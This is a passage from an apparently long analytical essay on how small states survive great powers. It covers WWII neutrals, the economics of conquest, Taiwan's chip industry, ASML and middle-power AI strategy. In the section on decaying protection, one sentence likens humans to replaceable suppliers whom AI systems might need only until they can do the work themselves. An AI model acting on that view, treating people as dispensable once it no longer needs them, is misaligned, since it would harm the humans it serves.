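### Did prices follow the war?

If Fox was right, concessions to Germany should have grown while it was winning and shrunk afterwards. The table shows Golson's figures for Sweden. Terms of trade are export prices divided by import prices, with 1938 set at 100, so a lower number means Sweden's exports bought fewer imports.

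| Year | Exports to the German bloc (million 1938 kronor) | Terms of trade with the German bloc | Terms of trade with the Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 361 | 100 | 100 |
| 1939 | 437 | 95 | 90 |
| 1940 | 880 | 85 | 86 |
| 1941 | 862 | 88 | 64 |
| 1942 | 556 | 114 | 86 |
| 1943 | 523 | 97 | 77 |
| 1944 | 326 | 104 | 77 |

The quantities fit Fox's claim well. Sweden's exports to the German bloc doubled in 1940, stayed high in 1941 and then fell, though part of the rise came from the closing of other markets. Prices fit the claim less well. Sweden got poor terms from Germany in 1940 and 1941, but its best terms came in 1942, before the German defeat at Stalingrad, and they worsened in 1943 as Germany weakened. Golson suggests that Germany may have had the advantage on price that year because Sweden had reduced its deliveries.

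Golson's method also makes Sweden look better off than it was, because it calculates prices as value per ton. Sweden was exporting more machinery and importing more coal, so export prices seem to rise and import prices seem to fall even if the price of each good stays the same. The poor terms of trade in 1940 and 1941 were probably worse than the table shows, and the gains of 1942 and 1944 may have been smaller.

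The Allies also bargained hard. In 1941 Sweden got 36 per cent less from them for a given quantity of exports than it had in 1938, partly because of the blockade.

Between 1939 and 1944 Sweden imported about 1.8 billion kronor more from the German bloc than it exported there, equal to almost 15 per cent of its 1938 national income. But a trade balance counts a krona's worth of coal the same as a krona's worth of ball bearings, so it doesn't show whether the trade helped Sweden more than it helped Germany's war effort.

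### Why Germany did not invade

Golson's map of Europe in September 1939 shows sixteen neutral states, excluding the Baltic countries and the smallest states. By June 1941 only Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey were still neutral. Of the other ten, Germany had occupied six, and four had joined its side.

Army size does not explain which neutrals Germany left alone. Sweden could mobilise about 403,000 men and Switzerland 435,000, but Belgium had 600,000 and Yugoslavia 700,000, and Germany invaded both. Germany began the war with 4,700 tanks, while Sweden and Switzerland had none. Armed deterrence is a more convincing explanation where the terrain favoured the defender, as in the Alps. German staff officers drew up plans to invade Switzerland in 1940, but Hitler never ordered the attack. Golson cites work by Bruno Frey and Marcel Kucher showing that the prices of Swiss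 government bonds after June 1940 implied little fear of invasion. But the prices do not show whether investors trusted the army, Switzerland's concessions or both.

Location explains more about which neutrals Germany invaded. Belgium and the Netherlands lay on its way to France, and Denmark on its way to Norway. Norway offered bases on the Atlantic and controlled the ice-free port used to ship Swedish iron ore. Once Germany held Norway, it could obtain the ore without conquering Sweden. Germany could also reach Italy through Austria, so it did not need to conquer Switzerland. The sea and British naval power protected Ireland, and the straits partly protected Turkey. Spain fits this explanation less well, because it lay on the way to Gibraltar, which Germany wanted to capture. Hitler planned to attack Gibraltar in early 1941 but wanted Franco's consent, and he gave up the plan after Franco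 refused in December 1940.

Germany's other campaigns best explain why it didn't invade Sweden or Switzerland in the later years of the war. From June 1941 most of its army was fighting in the Soviet Union, and by August 1943 it had few troops to spare for punishing Sweden for ending German military transit. But this does not explain the months after the fall of France, when Germany had plenty of idle divisions. In those months Sweden opened its railways to German troops, and Switzerland granted Germany the first large credit. If concessions ever prevented an invasion, they probably did so then.

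Concessions could not always prevent invasion. Golson doubts that Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark or Norway could have offered enough to outweigh their strategic value. Signing the Tripartite Pact did not save Yugoslavia, because a coup then made its promise worthless. Bargains seem to have worked where invasion was only moderately attractive to begin with and the government could be relied on to keep its promises.

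Golson's figures cannot prove that concessions saved neutrals from invasion, because they measure what the neutrals gave but not what German leaders expected to gain by invading. Without an independent estimate of that expected gain, we can judge whether a neutral offered enough only by whether Germany invaded it.

### The moral charge and the defence

Critics accuse the neutrals, especially Switzerland, of helping Germany fight longer and profiting from plunder and murder. The Swiss writer Jean Ziegler called the Swiss government more docile than Vichy, the French regime that collaborated with Germany. These accusations resurfaced in the 1990s, when the United States Senate held hearings on the assets of Holocaust victims. Swiss banks settled a lawsuit by survivors and heirs for $1.25 billion.

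The main defence of the neutrals' help to Germany is that they needed to give it to survive. Churchill asked what it mattered if Switzerland had given Germany too much "to keep herself alive". Golson asks whether Sweden should have let its people starve and freeze rather than sell ore for coal and food, and points out that both countries also supplied the Allies. Sweden passed intelligence to the Allies and took in most of Denmark's Jews in 1943. Switzerland represented the interests of warring states in enemy territory and looked after prisoners of war. Golson declines to weigh these services against the help to Germany, arguing that any such measure would be subjective.

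The argument that neutrals had to trade with Germany to survive is strongest for 1940 to 1942, when Germany could have invaded and no ally could have come to help. It is weaker for the gold Switzerland kept buying from Germany late in the war, after the Allies had warned that much of it was stolen. It hardly justifies the Swiss decision of August 1942 to turn back Jewish refugees at the border, since Germany had not made peace conditional on keeping them out.

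## Why neutrality failed in Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and the Baltic states

Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were all neutral when the war began in September 1939. By August 1940 Germany had occupied the first three and the Soviet Union had annexed the others. Some of them had kept the rules of neutrality more strictly than Sweden or Switzerland did.

### Norway

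Norway had kept out of the First World War by leaning towards Britain. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of that war, calls Norway "the neutral ally" because Britain controlled its merchant fleet from April 1917. Fox found that Norway's leaders again worried mostly about British pressure in 1939. They did not foresee a German attack. The Allies also thought the coast from Trondheim to Narvik was out of Germany's reach. On paper the Norwegian army could mobilise 90,000 men, but by April 1940 it had only 16,000 under arms.

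Germany at first preferred Norway to stay neutral. Germany imported about six million tons of Swedish iron ore a year, about half of it through Narvik, an ice-free Norwegian port. From there German ships could sail south inside Norwegian waters, where the British navy had no right to attack them. Ziemke, in *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, a US Army history, therefore judges that Germany's early interest in Norwegian neutrality was sincere. In October 1939 Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, proposed acquiring bases in Norway, but his own staff objected that Germany would lose the protection of neutral waters. On 1 January 1940 the chiefs of staff of the army and the armed forces agreed to leave Norway neutral unless Britain threatened its neutrality.

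After the Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, Britain and France planned to send troops to the Finns through Narvik. Two brigades would have occupied the railway to the Swedish mines before two more went on to Finland. Norway and Sweden refused to let the troops through.

In February the German tanker *Altmark* entered Norwegian waters carrying 300 captured British seamen. The Norwegian naval command suspected that prisoners were aboard but let the ship continue. On 16 February the British destroyer *Cossack* followed it into a fjord, ignored the protests of Norwegian naval vessels and freed the prisoners. Hitler concluded that Britain would no longer respect Norway's neutrality and ordered the planners to work faster. The directive of 1 March aimed to forestall British intervention, secure the ore, and gain naval and air bases for attacks on Britain.

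Finland made peace on 12 March, which removed the Allies' pretext for landing in Norway. On 26 March Raeder told Hitler that the danger of an Allied landing was no longer acute, but advised invading anyway. He thought Germany would have to invade sooner or later, and that the nights would soon be too short to hide the fleet. Meanwhile, the Allies decided to mine Norwegian waters and to land troops if Germany reacted. British ships laid the mines on the morning of 8 April. The Spectator (1941) notes that the Norwegian government resolved that day to clear them with its own navy. But German warships were already at sea, and early on 9 April they landed troops at ports from Oslo to Narvik.

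Germany described its invasion of Denmark and Norway as a measure to protect their neutrality (Quinlan-Flatter, 2021, *One story, different voices*). At the Nuremberg trial, the defence argued that Germany had acted to prevent an Allied landing. According to a United Nations review of the judgment, the tribunal rejected this because the German plans could at most have prevented an Allied occupation at some future date, and because it found that Germany had wanted bases. Ziemke found no evidence that Hitler knew of the Allied minelaying plan.

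Fear of Britain probably played some part, since it had changed Hitler's mind in February. Norway was a buffer state like the one in the first section. Germany valued Norway's independence but came to doubt that it could keep the British out. Norway could not remove that doubt by behaving more impartially, because the doubt was about its strength.

Norway's best alternative was to mobilise earlier. Germany planned to seize the main towns before the army could assemble, which would deprive Norway of eight of its sixteen regiments and nearly all its artillery. There was some warning. British aircraft sighted German warships on 7 April, and survivors of a sunken German transport, some of them in uniform, came ashore in Norway before the landings. Even with a small force on duty, the coastal forts at Oslo sank the new German cruiser *Blücher*, which gave the government time to escape.

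An alliance with Britain looks less promising. It would have given Germany a stronger reason to attack, and Britain had few troops to send. The forces that Britain and France did send had left by 8 June, and the Norwegian army surrendered the next day.

The invasion of Norway may have been a mistake for Germany. By the end of June its navy had only one heavy cruiser, two light cruisers and four destroyers fit for action. General Walter Warlimont, a senior German staff officer, later argued that the Allies would have had to abandon any foothold in Norway once Germany attacked France. Norway's safety depended on German leaders correctly judging beforehand whether an invasion was worthwhile.

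### Denmark

Denmark's foreign minister, Peter Munch, believed that almost complete disarmament was Denmark's only option. His Dutch counterpart, Eelco van Kleffens, records this in *The Gathering Storm*, a chapter of a wartime memoir. Denmark is flat, borders Germany and had no ally that could reach it in time. On 31 May 1939 it signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, which Norway and Sweden had refused to do when Germany offered them one.

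Germany had no dispute with Denmark that would have led to war. Its main military objective there was two airfields at Aalborg, in northern Jutland, which would help it control the approaches to Norway. According to Ziemke, the first planners assumed that Germany could get bases in Denmark by threatening to occupy it. In late February 1940 a new planning staff decided not to rely on threats and planned to occupy the whole country. German troops invaded on 9 April, and the Danish government surrendered within hours. The Nuremberg tribunal noted that the defendants had never offered an excuse for this attack.

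Probably no Danish policy would have kept Germany out. More troops might have delayed the invasion of Norway slightly, but only with many Danish deaths. Offering Germany the airfields in advance might not have helped, because German planners had decided that bases obtained by pressure were too uncertain. Denmark surrendered at once and lost control of its foreign policy, but it kept its own parliament and government until August 1943.

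### The Netherlands

Neutrality had worked for the Netherlands in 1914. The German army marched through Belgium and around Dutch territory, partly because its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could import goods during a blockade. Some Dutch people concluded that their territory was so important to the balance of power that no great power would let another take it (Klinkert 2023, *Michael Calmeyer*). Van Kleffens makes the same argument in the memoir's *Introduction*. By this reasoning, the Netherlands had to avoid commitments to any great power. It even declined a non-aggression pact that Hitler offered in 1936.

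But the prospect of war with rivals deters an attacker only if it is not already fighting them. By May 1940 Germany was already at war with Britain and France, so invading the Netherlands risked little further retaliation from them.

On 26 August 1939, Germany promised to respect Dutch territory at all times, but added that it would have to protect its own interests if the Dutch failed to resist an intrusion by another power. Three months earlier, Hitler had told German commanders that they must occupy the Dutch and Belgian air bases and that "declarations of neutrality must be ignored" (quoted in Wight and Yost, 2023, *Switzerland, the Low Countries, and Scandinavia in The World in March 1939*). He wanted the bases for the war against Britain, and also feared that the Allies would advance through the Low Countries to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.

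The Dutch government did not trust the promise. *Wouter Linmans* (2021), a Leiden University article about that historian's dissertation, reports that all the major parties wanted to invest in the armed forces from 1935. But the Dutch arms industry was small, so the country had to order weapons abroad. Van Kleffens recalls in *To Arms for Defense* that Germany took partial payment in advance for anti-aircraft guns, delivered one or two, and stopped. The Dutch army relied on flooding low-lying land and blowing up bridges to slow an invader until help came.

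But the government had not arranged for that help. Klinkert writes that it ruled out military planning with France or Britain, even in secret, because it feared provoking a German attack. Dutch officers could not know when Allied troops would arrive or how many. On 4 May 1940 the government received a reliable report that Germany might invade within days, but it did not warn the Allies. Van Kleffens feared that a warning would leak and let Germany accuse the Netherlands of breaking its neutrality. The government instead sent sealed orders to its envoys in London and Paris. When Germany invaded on 10 May, the government sent them a code word telling them to open the orders and ask for help, as van Kleffens describes in *The Bolt from the Blue*.

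Although the Netherlands was neutral, Germany accused it of colluding with the Allies. The Nuremberg tribunal later found no evidence that Britain and France had been planning to occupy the country. Most Dutch forces surrendered after five days, when German bombers had destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. Van Kleffens claims that Germany had expected to win in one day.

Germany would still have wanted the air bases if the Dutch had planned jointly with the Allies. Joint planning might have prolonged the fighting, but probably not by much, since France collapsed within six weeks. An alliance in the mid-1930s, before Germany had rearmed, might have mattered more. The Dutch gained little from their restraint, though they could not have been sure in 1939 that Germany would attack whatever they did.

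### Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The protocol put Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere, and a second agreement in September added Lithuania. The three states could no longer expect either power to oppose the other's demands on them.

Estonia interned the Polish submarine *Orzeł*, as the law of neutrality required, but it escaped from Tallinn on 18 September. The Soviet Union used the escape to question Estonia's neutrality, according to Communist Crimes' *Timeline Soviet occupation Baltic states*. On 24 September, the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia. Estonia agreed on 28 September, Latvia on 5 October and Lithuania on 10 October, in treaties that described the arrangement as mutual assistance. Lithuania received the Vilnius region in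 return.

According to *The Loss of the Baltics' Independence* (2018), an article from the Estonian security think tank ICDS, the Baltic governments believed that Germany would win in the west and then crush the Soviet Union, so they made concessions to the Soviets to gain time. Germany did attack the Soviet Union in June 1941, but the Baltic states had lost their independence a year earlier, and Germany occupied them without restoring it.

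Soviet forces used their Estonian bases during the war against Finland, as Crowe covers in a history of Baltic diplomacy. In late May and early June 1940, as Germany was defeating France, the Soviet Union accused Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania of plotting against it. In mid-June it demanded that they form new governments and admit more Soviet troops, and all three accepted. The new governments held elections with only approved candidates, and the Soviet Union annexed the three countries in August.

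The Baltic states were far from defenceless in 1939. ICDS estimates that together they could have mobilised about 570,000 men, compared with Finland's 295,000, though by a lower estimate they had weapons for only 340,000. They had about 900 artillery pieces and more than 400 aircraft, while Finland had 418 and 114. But Finland had a border that was much easier to defend, and could import weapons through Scandinavia. The Baltic states had no comparable route after Poland fell.

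The Baltic states had not prepared to fight together either. Estonia's leaders saw the Soviet Union as the main threat, Latvia's generals feared Germany more, and Lithuania had territorial disputes with Poland and Germany. The three had agreed in 1934 to support one another diplomatically, yet Estonia and Latvia did nothing when Poland gave Lithuania an ultimatum in 1938.

ICDS argues that the three Baltic states could have fought, defended their neutrality in earnest, or jointly refused the Soviet demands and appealed to the League of Nations. It thinks their position in 1939 was not completely hopeless, and blames their authoritarian governments for the outcome. They could certainly have refused, but it is less clear that refusing would have saved them. The League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, but this did not stop the attack, and no great power was both able and willing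 to send the Baltic states an army.

### Comparison with the neutrals that survived

The table compares these states with three neutrals that Germany left alone. The ratings are rough judgements from the point of view of the most likely attacker, which was the Soviet Union for the Baltic states and Germany for the rest.

| State | Value as a route or base | Cost of attack | Value of trade left intact | Great powers agreed to divide the area |
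|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | High | High at sea, moderate on land | High | No |
| Denmark | High | Very low | Moderate | No |
| Netherlands | High | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Baltic states | High | Moderate in 1939, low in 1940 | Low | Yes |
| Sweden | Low after April 1940 | Moderate | High | No |
| Switzerland | Low | High | High | No |
| Turkey | Moderate | High | Moderate | No |

The value of a state's territory best distinguishes the states whose neutrality held from those whose neutrality failed. How hard a state was to attack helps explain why Germany invaded Denmark but not Switzerland, but Germany took Norway despite heavy naval losses. Trade is a weaker guide, because it protects a state only if conquest would interrupt it. Germany expected to keep receiving ore through Narvik after taking the port, and Danish farms kept supplying Germany under occupation.

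If rival powers agree to divide an area, an attacker no longer has to fear their reactions. In one of the earlier examples, those reactions would reduce the value of conquest by 35, leaving it worth 10 to the attacker, less than the 15 it would get from leaving the state independent. If the rival consents in advance, that loss disappears and conquest is worth 45. Turkey avoided this danger because Germany never agreed to the Soviet Union's request, made in November 1940, that it accept Soviet bases near the Turkish straits.

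The sample is small, and a territory is easy to rate as valuable once somebody has invaded it. The cases also affected one another, since the conquest of Norway made Sweden's territory less valuable to Germany.

### Impartial conduct when the territory is needed

Norway refused Allied troops passage and prepared to clear British mines. The Netherlands withheld its intelligence from the countries most likely to help it. Denmark had a non-aggression treaty with Germany. None of this protected them, because Germany wanted airfields, ports and roads, and a neutral state could not provide these without giving up its neutrality.

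The Netherlands was neutral, armed and unallied in both world wars, but Germany went around it in 1914 and invaded it in 1940 because German needs had changed. In 1914 Moltke wanted to keep a trade route open, and aircraft could not yet do much damage to Britain. By 1940 Hitler wanted air bases for attacking Britain. Spain lay on the way to Gibraltar and was not invaded, but this doesn't count against the explanation, because Franco openly favoured Germany.

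Impartial conduct can still affect what other countries do after an attack. Germany's invasion of neutral Belgium in 1914 turned public opinion in many countries against it. ICDS reports that Soviet planners in 1939 worried about a similar reaction if the Baltic states defended their neutrality even briefly. The Norwegian and Dutch governments went into exile, kept their allies' recognition and returned in 1945. The Baltic governments, which had told the world that the base treaties were voluntary, formed no governments in exile. But this difference probably mattered less than the fact that Western armies liberated the Netherlands while the Red Army drove the Germans out of the Baltic states and reoccupied them.

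### What a garrison changes

The base treaty allowed the Soviet Union to station up to 25,000 troops in Estonia, whose peacetime army numbered 22,500. By June 1940 Soviet troops already held positions inside the country, and more were waiting at the border. ICDS thinks resistance was possible in 1939 but calls large-scale armed resistance in 1940 hopeless.

Golson's model, in which concessions must be worth more to the great power than an invasion, helps to show why bases are a dangerous concession. Suppose the great power expects a net gain of 10 from an invasion and accepts bases worth 15 instead. Once its troops are inside the country, an invasion becomes easier. If this raises the net gain to 30, the small state must offer further concessions worth more than 15, and it now has less power to refuse. Selling ore does not make the seller easier to invade.

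Finland refused the Soviet demands in 1939, fought and stayed independent. This seems to confirm the danger of giving way, but it doesn't prove that Estonia could have done the same, because Finland had better terrain and a supply route. A garrison also doesn't always lead to annexation. After making peace in 1944, Finland leased the Soviet Union a naval base at Porkkala, close to Helsinki, and the Soviet Union returned it in 1956. A state that admits a garrison may survive if the great power wants only the base, but it will find it much harder to resist if the great power later wants more.

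## Being worth more independent than conquered

Germany kept receiving food from Denmark after occupying it, so being a useful supplier did little to protect Denmark. Supplying a good makes a small state safer only if the great power needs the good, cannot replace it soon, and expects to lose much of it by seizing the state.

Suppliers of raw materials often meet the first two conditions but not the last. Japan lost most of its imported oil in 1941, when the United States, Britain and the Dutch stopped selling to it. It then attacked the Dutch East Indies. Dutch engineers wrecked many wells and refineries before they retreated, but the oil was still in the ground, and by 1943 Japan had restored most of the pre-war output.

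Money and skills are harder to seize than oil wells. Iraq captured Kuwait's wells in 1990, but Kuwaiti banks had already transferred their cash abroad electronically. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) takes this example from the political scientist Richard Rosecrance.

In an invented example, a small state's industry makes goods worth 100 to a great power, which buys them for 70 and so gains 30. If the great power conquered the state, it would pay only 40 to keep the industry running, but output would fall. It would gain 50 (90 − 40) from a mine that kept 90 per cent of its output, which is more than it gains from trade, but would lose 20 on a network of specialist firms that kept only 20 per cent. Even before counting the costs of war and occupation, conquest beats trade here only if more than 70 per cent of the output survives.

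### What occupiers took from industrial economies

Many scholars assumed that nobody could profit from occupying a modern industrial country, because a nationalist population would strike, sabotage and fight until the occupation cost more than it yielded. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) tested this "quagmire" view on five cases: the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, the German occupation of western Europe from 1940 to 1944, and the Soviet sphere in eastern Europe.

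Liberman found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and extract a great deal. Industrial development helped them, since people who do not grow their own food must work for whoever controls wages and rations. Per person, western Europeans contributed far more to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did. Under the armistice of 1940, Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the occupation. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White rank these charges among the largest international transfers. Liberman attributed the poor returns in Belgium in the First World War, and at first in the Ruhr, to occupiers who were not ruthless enough.

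Liberman's rule of thumb is that a conquered economy is worth about half as much as a committed ally's. If a great power at war can mobilise 40 per cent of an ally's output, it could expect about 20 per cent of a conquered country's. A neutral country that supplies 5 per cent of its output, and charges for it, looks much less valuable. The volume of a small state's trade will rarely match what an occupier could take, so the state needs to supply something special.

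These estimates leave out the cost of the war, sanctions by other states and the strategic value of the territory. In the first section's inequality, Liberman measured the economic gain from conquest minus the cost of occupation. Alex Danchev objected in his review, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), that this measure makes conquest look better than it is, since Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War and Japan's expansion led to war with the United States. Liberman had conceded that such reactions make most conquests unprofitable. But the reactions depend on other great powers, so a small state without friends cannot rely on them.

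Brooks raises two more objections. The first is that Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and hold, and a population that resists little during an invasion will probably resist little afterwards. The Germans might have found Britain much harder to exploit than France. The second is that the only case after 1945, the Soviet sphere, is also the weakest evidence that conquest pays. A 1988 report put the annual Soviet subsidy to eastern European allies at $17 billion, and an earlier estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire as high as 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980. Still, Brooks accepts Liberman's main correction, that we can't simply assume a conquered people will make the occupation unprofitable.

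### Why skills and networks lose value when seized

Stephen Van Evera argued that an occupier would have to ban the computers, photocopiers and foreign travel on which a high-technology economy depends, because rebels could use them too. Liberman replied that the same technology helps the police. Brooks agrees with Liberman on this but argues that conquest would damage an advanced economy even if nobody resisted.

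An occupier can ship machines home, but many are of little use without the workers who know how to run them. It can move a few scientists, as the Soviet Union did with Germans after 1945, but not a whole workforce. Investors are unlikely to finance risky new products under a ruler who could confiscate the profits. Engineers are also harder to supervise than miners, because a guard can see whether a miner is digging but not whether an engineer is stuck on a hard problem or stalling. Closer supervision tends to reduce innovation, so the losses would grow over time.

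Production also crosses borders. A conqueror could once capture every stage of making a car, but now it might get only the factory that makes transmissions. It could sell them to the foreign carmaker, but the carmaker would have good reason to switch suppliers because fighting could destroy the factory or sanctions could block its exports. Brooks notes that production is most dispersed in industries such as electronics and machinery, which matter most for military power.

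Brooks presents these as deductions and considers none of them decisive alone. The deductions remain largely untested because no great power has since conquered a highly advanced economy. Dispersed production also has a drawback for the small state. If the carmaker can easily buy transmissions elsewhere, neither conquering the factory nor leaving it independent brings much gain. A small state is better protected if it supplies a part that nobody else can make and that it can make only with foreign help.

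### Who can do without the trade

Trade can also weaken a small state. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways trade gives a state power. Through the "supply effect", imports make the state richer and better armed. Through the "influence effect", its partners come to depend on the trade, so it can threaten to cut it off.

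Trade gives influence to whichever country would suffer less if it stopped. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Each country sold the other similar amounts, but stopping trade would have been a disaster for Bulgaria and a nuisance for Germany. Small economies are usually in Bulgaria's position when they trade with large ones.

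A small state gains leverage over a great power through trade only if its goods are much harder to replace than the goods it gets in return. Swedish ball bearings came close, but Sweden needed German coal at least as badly as Germany needed the bearings. So a government that wants leverage has to secure its own supplies as well as find something that others need.

### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan is the best-known modern case. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other firms' designs. In 2019 Taiwan had about 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, according to a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. In 2025 TSMC earned about 70 per cent of all contract chipmakers' revenue. Many people call this industry Taiwan's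 "silicon shield".

The shield might deter China because an invasion would cut off chips it needs, or because the United States would fight to protect its own supply. In the inequality, the first effect raises Taiwan's value to China when independent, and the second raises the cost of rivals' reactions.

The denial argument is that China could capture TSMC's factories but not use them. The factories need chemicals, spare parts, software and engineering support from Japan, Europe and the United States, whose governments would cut these off. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable for this reason. If so, capturing them would add little to China's gain from conquest.

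Jared McKinney and Peter Harris went further in *Broken Nest* (2021), proposing that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The threat is hard to make credible because, once an invasion had begun, carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy and hurt its friends for no further benefit. In 2022, Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, said such plans were unnecessary because the factories would stop without foreign supplies anyway.

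Both arguments address only China's economic motives. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and a government that wants the territory for political reasons may accept losing the factories. American export rules have also reduced how much China would lose if a war stopped production, by limiting the chips it can get from Taiwan. TSMC had to stop supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and later rules restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

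TSMC is building factories in the United States. On 4 December 2026 it broke ground on its fifth in Arizona (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The company had already committed $265 billion to its American operations and announced plans for another $100 billion that day. The site is due to have 12 factories, at least two of them for packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said at the ceremony that the share of Americans' cutting-edge chips made in the United States was heading from under 2 per cent to 40 and then 50 per cent, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026).

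If that happens, the United States will have less economic reason to defend Taiwan, but it has not happened yet. TSMC announced the project in 2020, and by July 2026 only the first factory was in production, making 4-nanometre chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would start arriving at the second factory in late 2026 and at the third in September 2027. TSMC already has a 2-nanometre process, and *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese government intends to keep the newest technology at home. Arizona is still due to get A14, the generation after 2-nanometre.

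The small manufacturers that supply TSMC and the electronics maker Foxconn are moving too. Taiwan is raising $4 billion to build them an industrial park in Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. This may earn Taiwan American goodwill, but it also helps the United States do without the island.

Taiwan's chip industry probably adds some deterrence against a Chinese invasion, mostly because losing it would hurt other countries, but nobody has found a good way to separate its effect from that of the sea and the American navy. China would have to cross a strait more than 100 kilometres wide and might have to fight the United States. It also did not invade in the decades before Taiwan led in chips, so the lack of an invasion since then does not prove that the industry deters one.

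### Lithography and the options for middle powers

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A conqueror would struggle to keep producing them, because the mirrors come from Germany and the light source from California. But relying on foreign parts gives other governments leverage over the Netherlands. Under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld permission for ASML to ship one of these machines to China in 2019, and in 2023 it restricted exports of some older models.

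Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies to countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI. One is to specialise, and it cites ASML and TSMC as examples. A government that specialises concentrates its investment on one or two parts of the AI supply chain and trades access to them for access to advanced models or computing power. It also needs the power to block foreign takeovers. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom.

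The other options are to align, share or hedge. The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States, offering money and energy in return for access to American AI, but a country that does this has little recourse if its patron's priorities change. The countries of the European Union share the cost of computing and bargain together, which works only if the members trust one another and follow common rules. Japan hedges by combining American computing and models with Japanese ones, which takes a lot of expertise and can make every supplier suspicious.

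Specialising offers the most leverage of the four options but is the hardest to plan. Chatham House admits that nobody knows which companies will hold positions like those of TSMC and ASML in the 2030s. TSMC took decades to get there, and a country without an existing industrial strength cannot simply choose to become indispensable. The four options are also mainly about access to AI, so a country could succeed at any of them and still be easy to invade.

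### Useful as a go-between

A small state can also be useful politically. Schroeder, whose survey found balancing uncommon, argued that scholars should study smaller states as "intermediary bodies" as well as weights in the balance of power. Such states separate great powers that would otherwise share a border, link them to one another, and do jobs that great powers cannot do themselves.

Luxembourg is a simple case of separation. In 1867 Napoleon III of France tried to buy it from the Dutch king, while Prussia had a garrison in its fortress. Neither France nor Prussia would let the other have it, and war seemed possible. The powers agreed at a conference in London to make Luxembourg neutral, Prussia withdrew its troops, and the fortress was demolished. Each rival gave up the territory in return for keeping the other out.

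The arrangement lasts only while both sides prefer it. Schroeder (1998), in *Making a Necessity of Virtue*, suggests that Austria-Hungary and Russia would have judged their interests very differently in July 1914 if they had still seen the Balkans as a useful buffer. By then they saw the region as a place to compete, and each was ready to risk a general war over Serbia. Schroeder also mentions periods when Poland was an "intermediary-victim". Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it up despite its position between them.

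Great powers often cannot mediate their own disputes. Algeria carried messages between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981 and helped free the American hostages in Tehran. A great power that conquered such a mediator would lose this service, since nobody trusts a mediator that one side controls. But mediation alone gives a great power little reason to spare a country whose territory it wants, because mediators are easy to replace. Several other states could have offered to do what Algeria did.

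### How the protection decays

A great power that depends on a single supplier has a strong reason to find another. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut the United States off from about nine-tenths of its natural rubber supply. American factories made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 but more than 700,000 tons in 1944. Natural rubber had seemed very hard to replace before 1942, largely because nobody had needed to try. Factories as complex as TSMC's take longer to copy, as the years of building in Arizona show, but a supplier still has to keep renewing its lead. Humans would be in the same position as these suppliers if AI systems needed their labour only until they could do the work themselves.

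Stockpiles weaken a supplier sooner. Suppose a halt in trade would cost the great power 4 a month and the small state 3. Over a year, the great power would lose 48 and the small state 36, so the small state could hold out longer. If the great power had six months' supply in store, it would lose only 24 while the small state still lost 36, and the small state's threat to stop selling would no longer be convincing. Stockpiling works less well for chips than for ore or oil, because stored chips become outdated.

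A valuable industry can also make its country a prize that each rival wants to deny the other. Suppose that in a war that stopped Taiwan's chip production, China would lose 30 and the United States 80. If China counted only its own loss, the chips would give it a reason to keep the peace. If it also counted half of America's loss as its own gain, stopping production would bring it a net gain of 40 − 30 = 10. The United States might likewise prefer to see the factories destroyed rather than in Chinese hands. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the protector is in danger too, because depending on Taiwan's chips may draw it into a war over them.

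A small state can reduce this danger by selling to both rivals on similar terms, so that neither would gain much advantage over the other by cutting off the supply. Sweden had some success with this in the Second World War, but American export controls make it much harder for Taiwan and the Netherlands.

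## Joining the strongest power

A small state that cannot sell to both rivals can side with the one it expects to win, a strategy called bandwagoning. Scholars disagree about which cases count as bandwagoning and therefore about how common it is.

### Giving in and joining for gain

Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats rather than to power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its strength, its distance, its ability to attack and its apparent intentions. Walt defines bandwagoning as giving in to the most threatening power. The weaker state makes lopsided concessions, accepts a lower rank and tolerates its ally's wrongdoing, often in the hope that the ally will attack another state instead.

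Walt thinks states seldom join the strongest power unless they are very weak, close to the power that threatens them, or short of allies. A state next door to that power may fall before help arrives. Walt also expects more states to join the stronger side once a war is under way.

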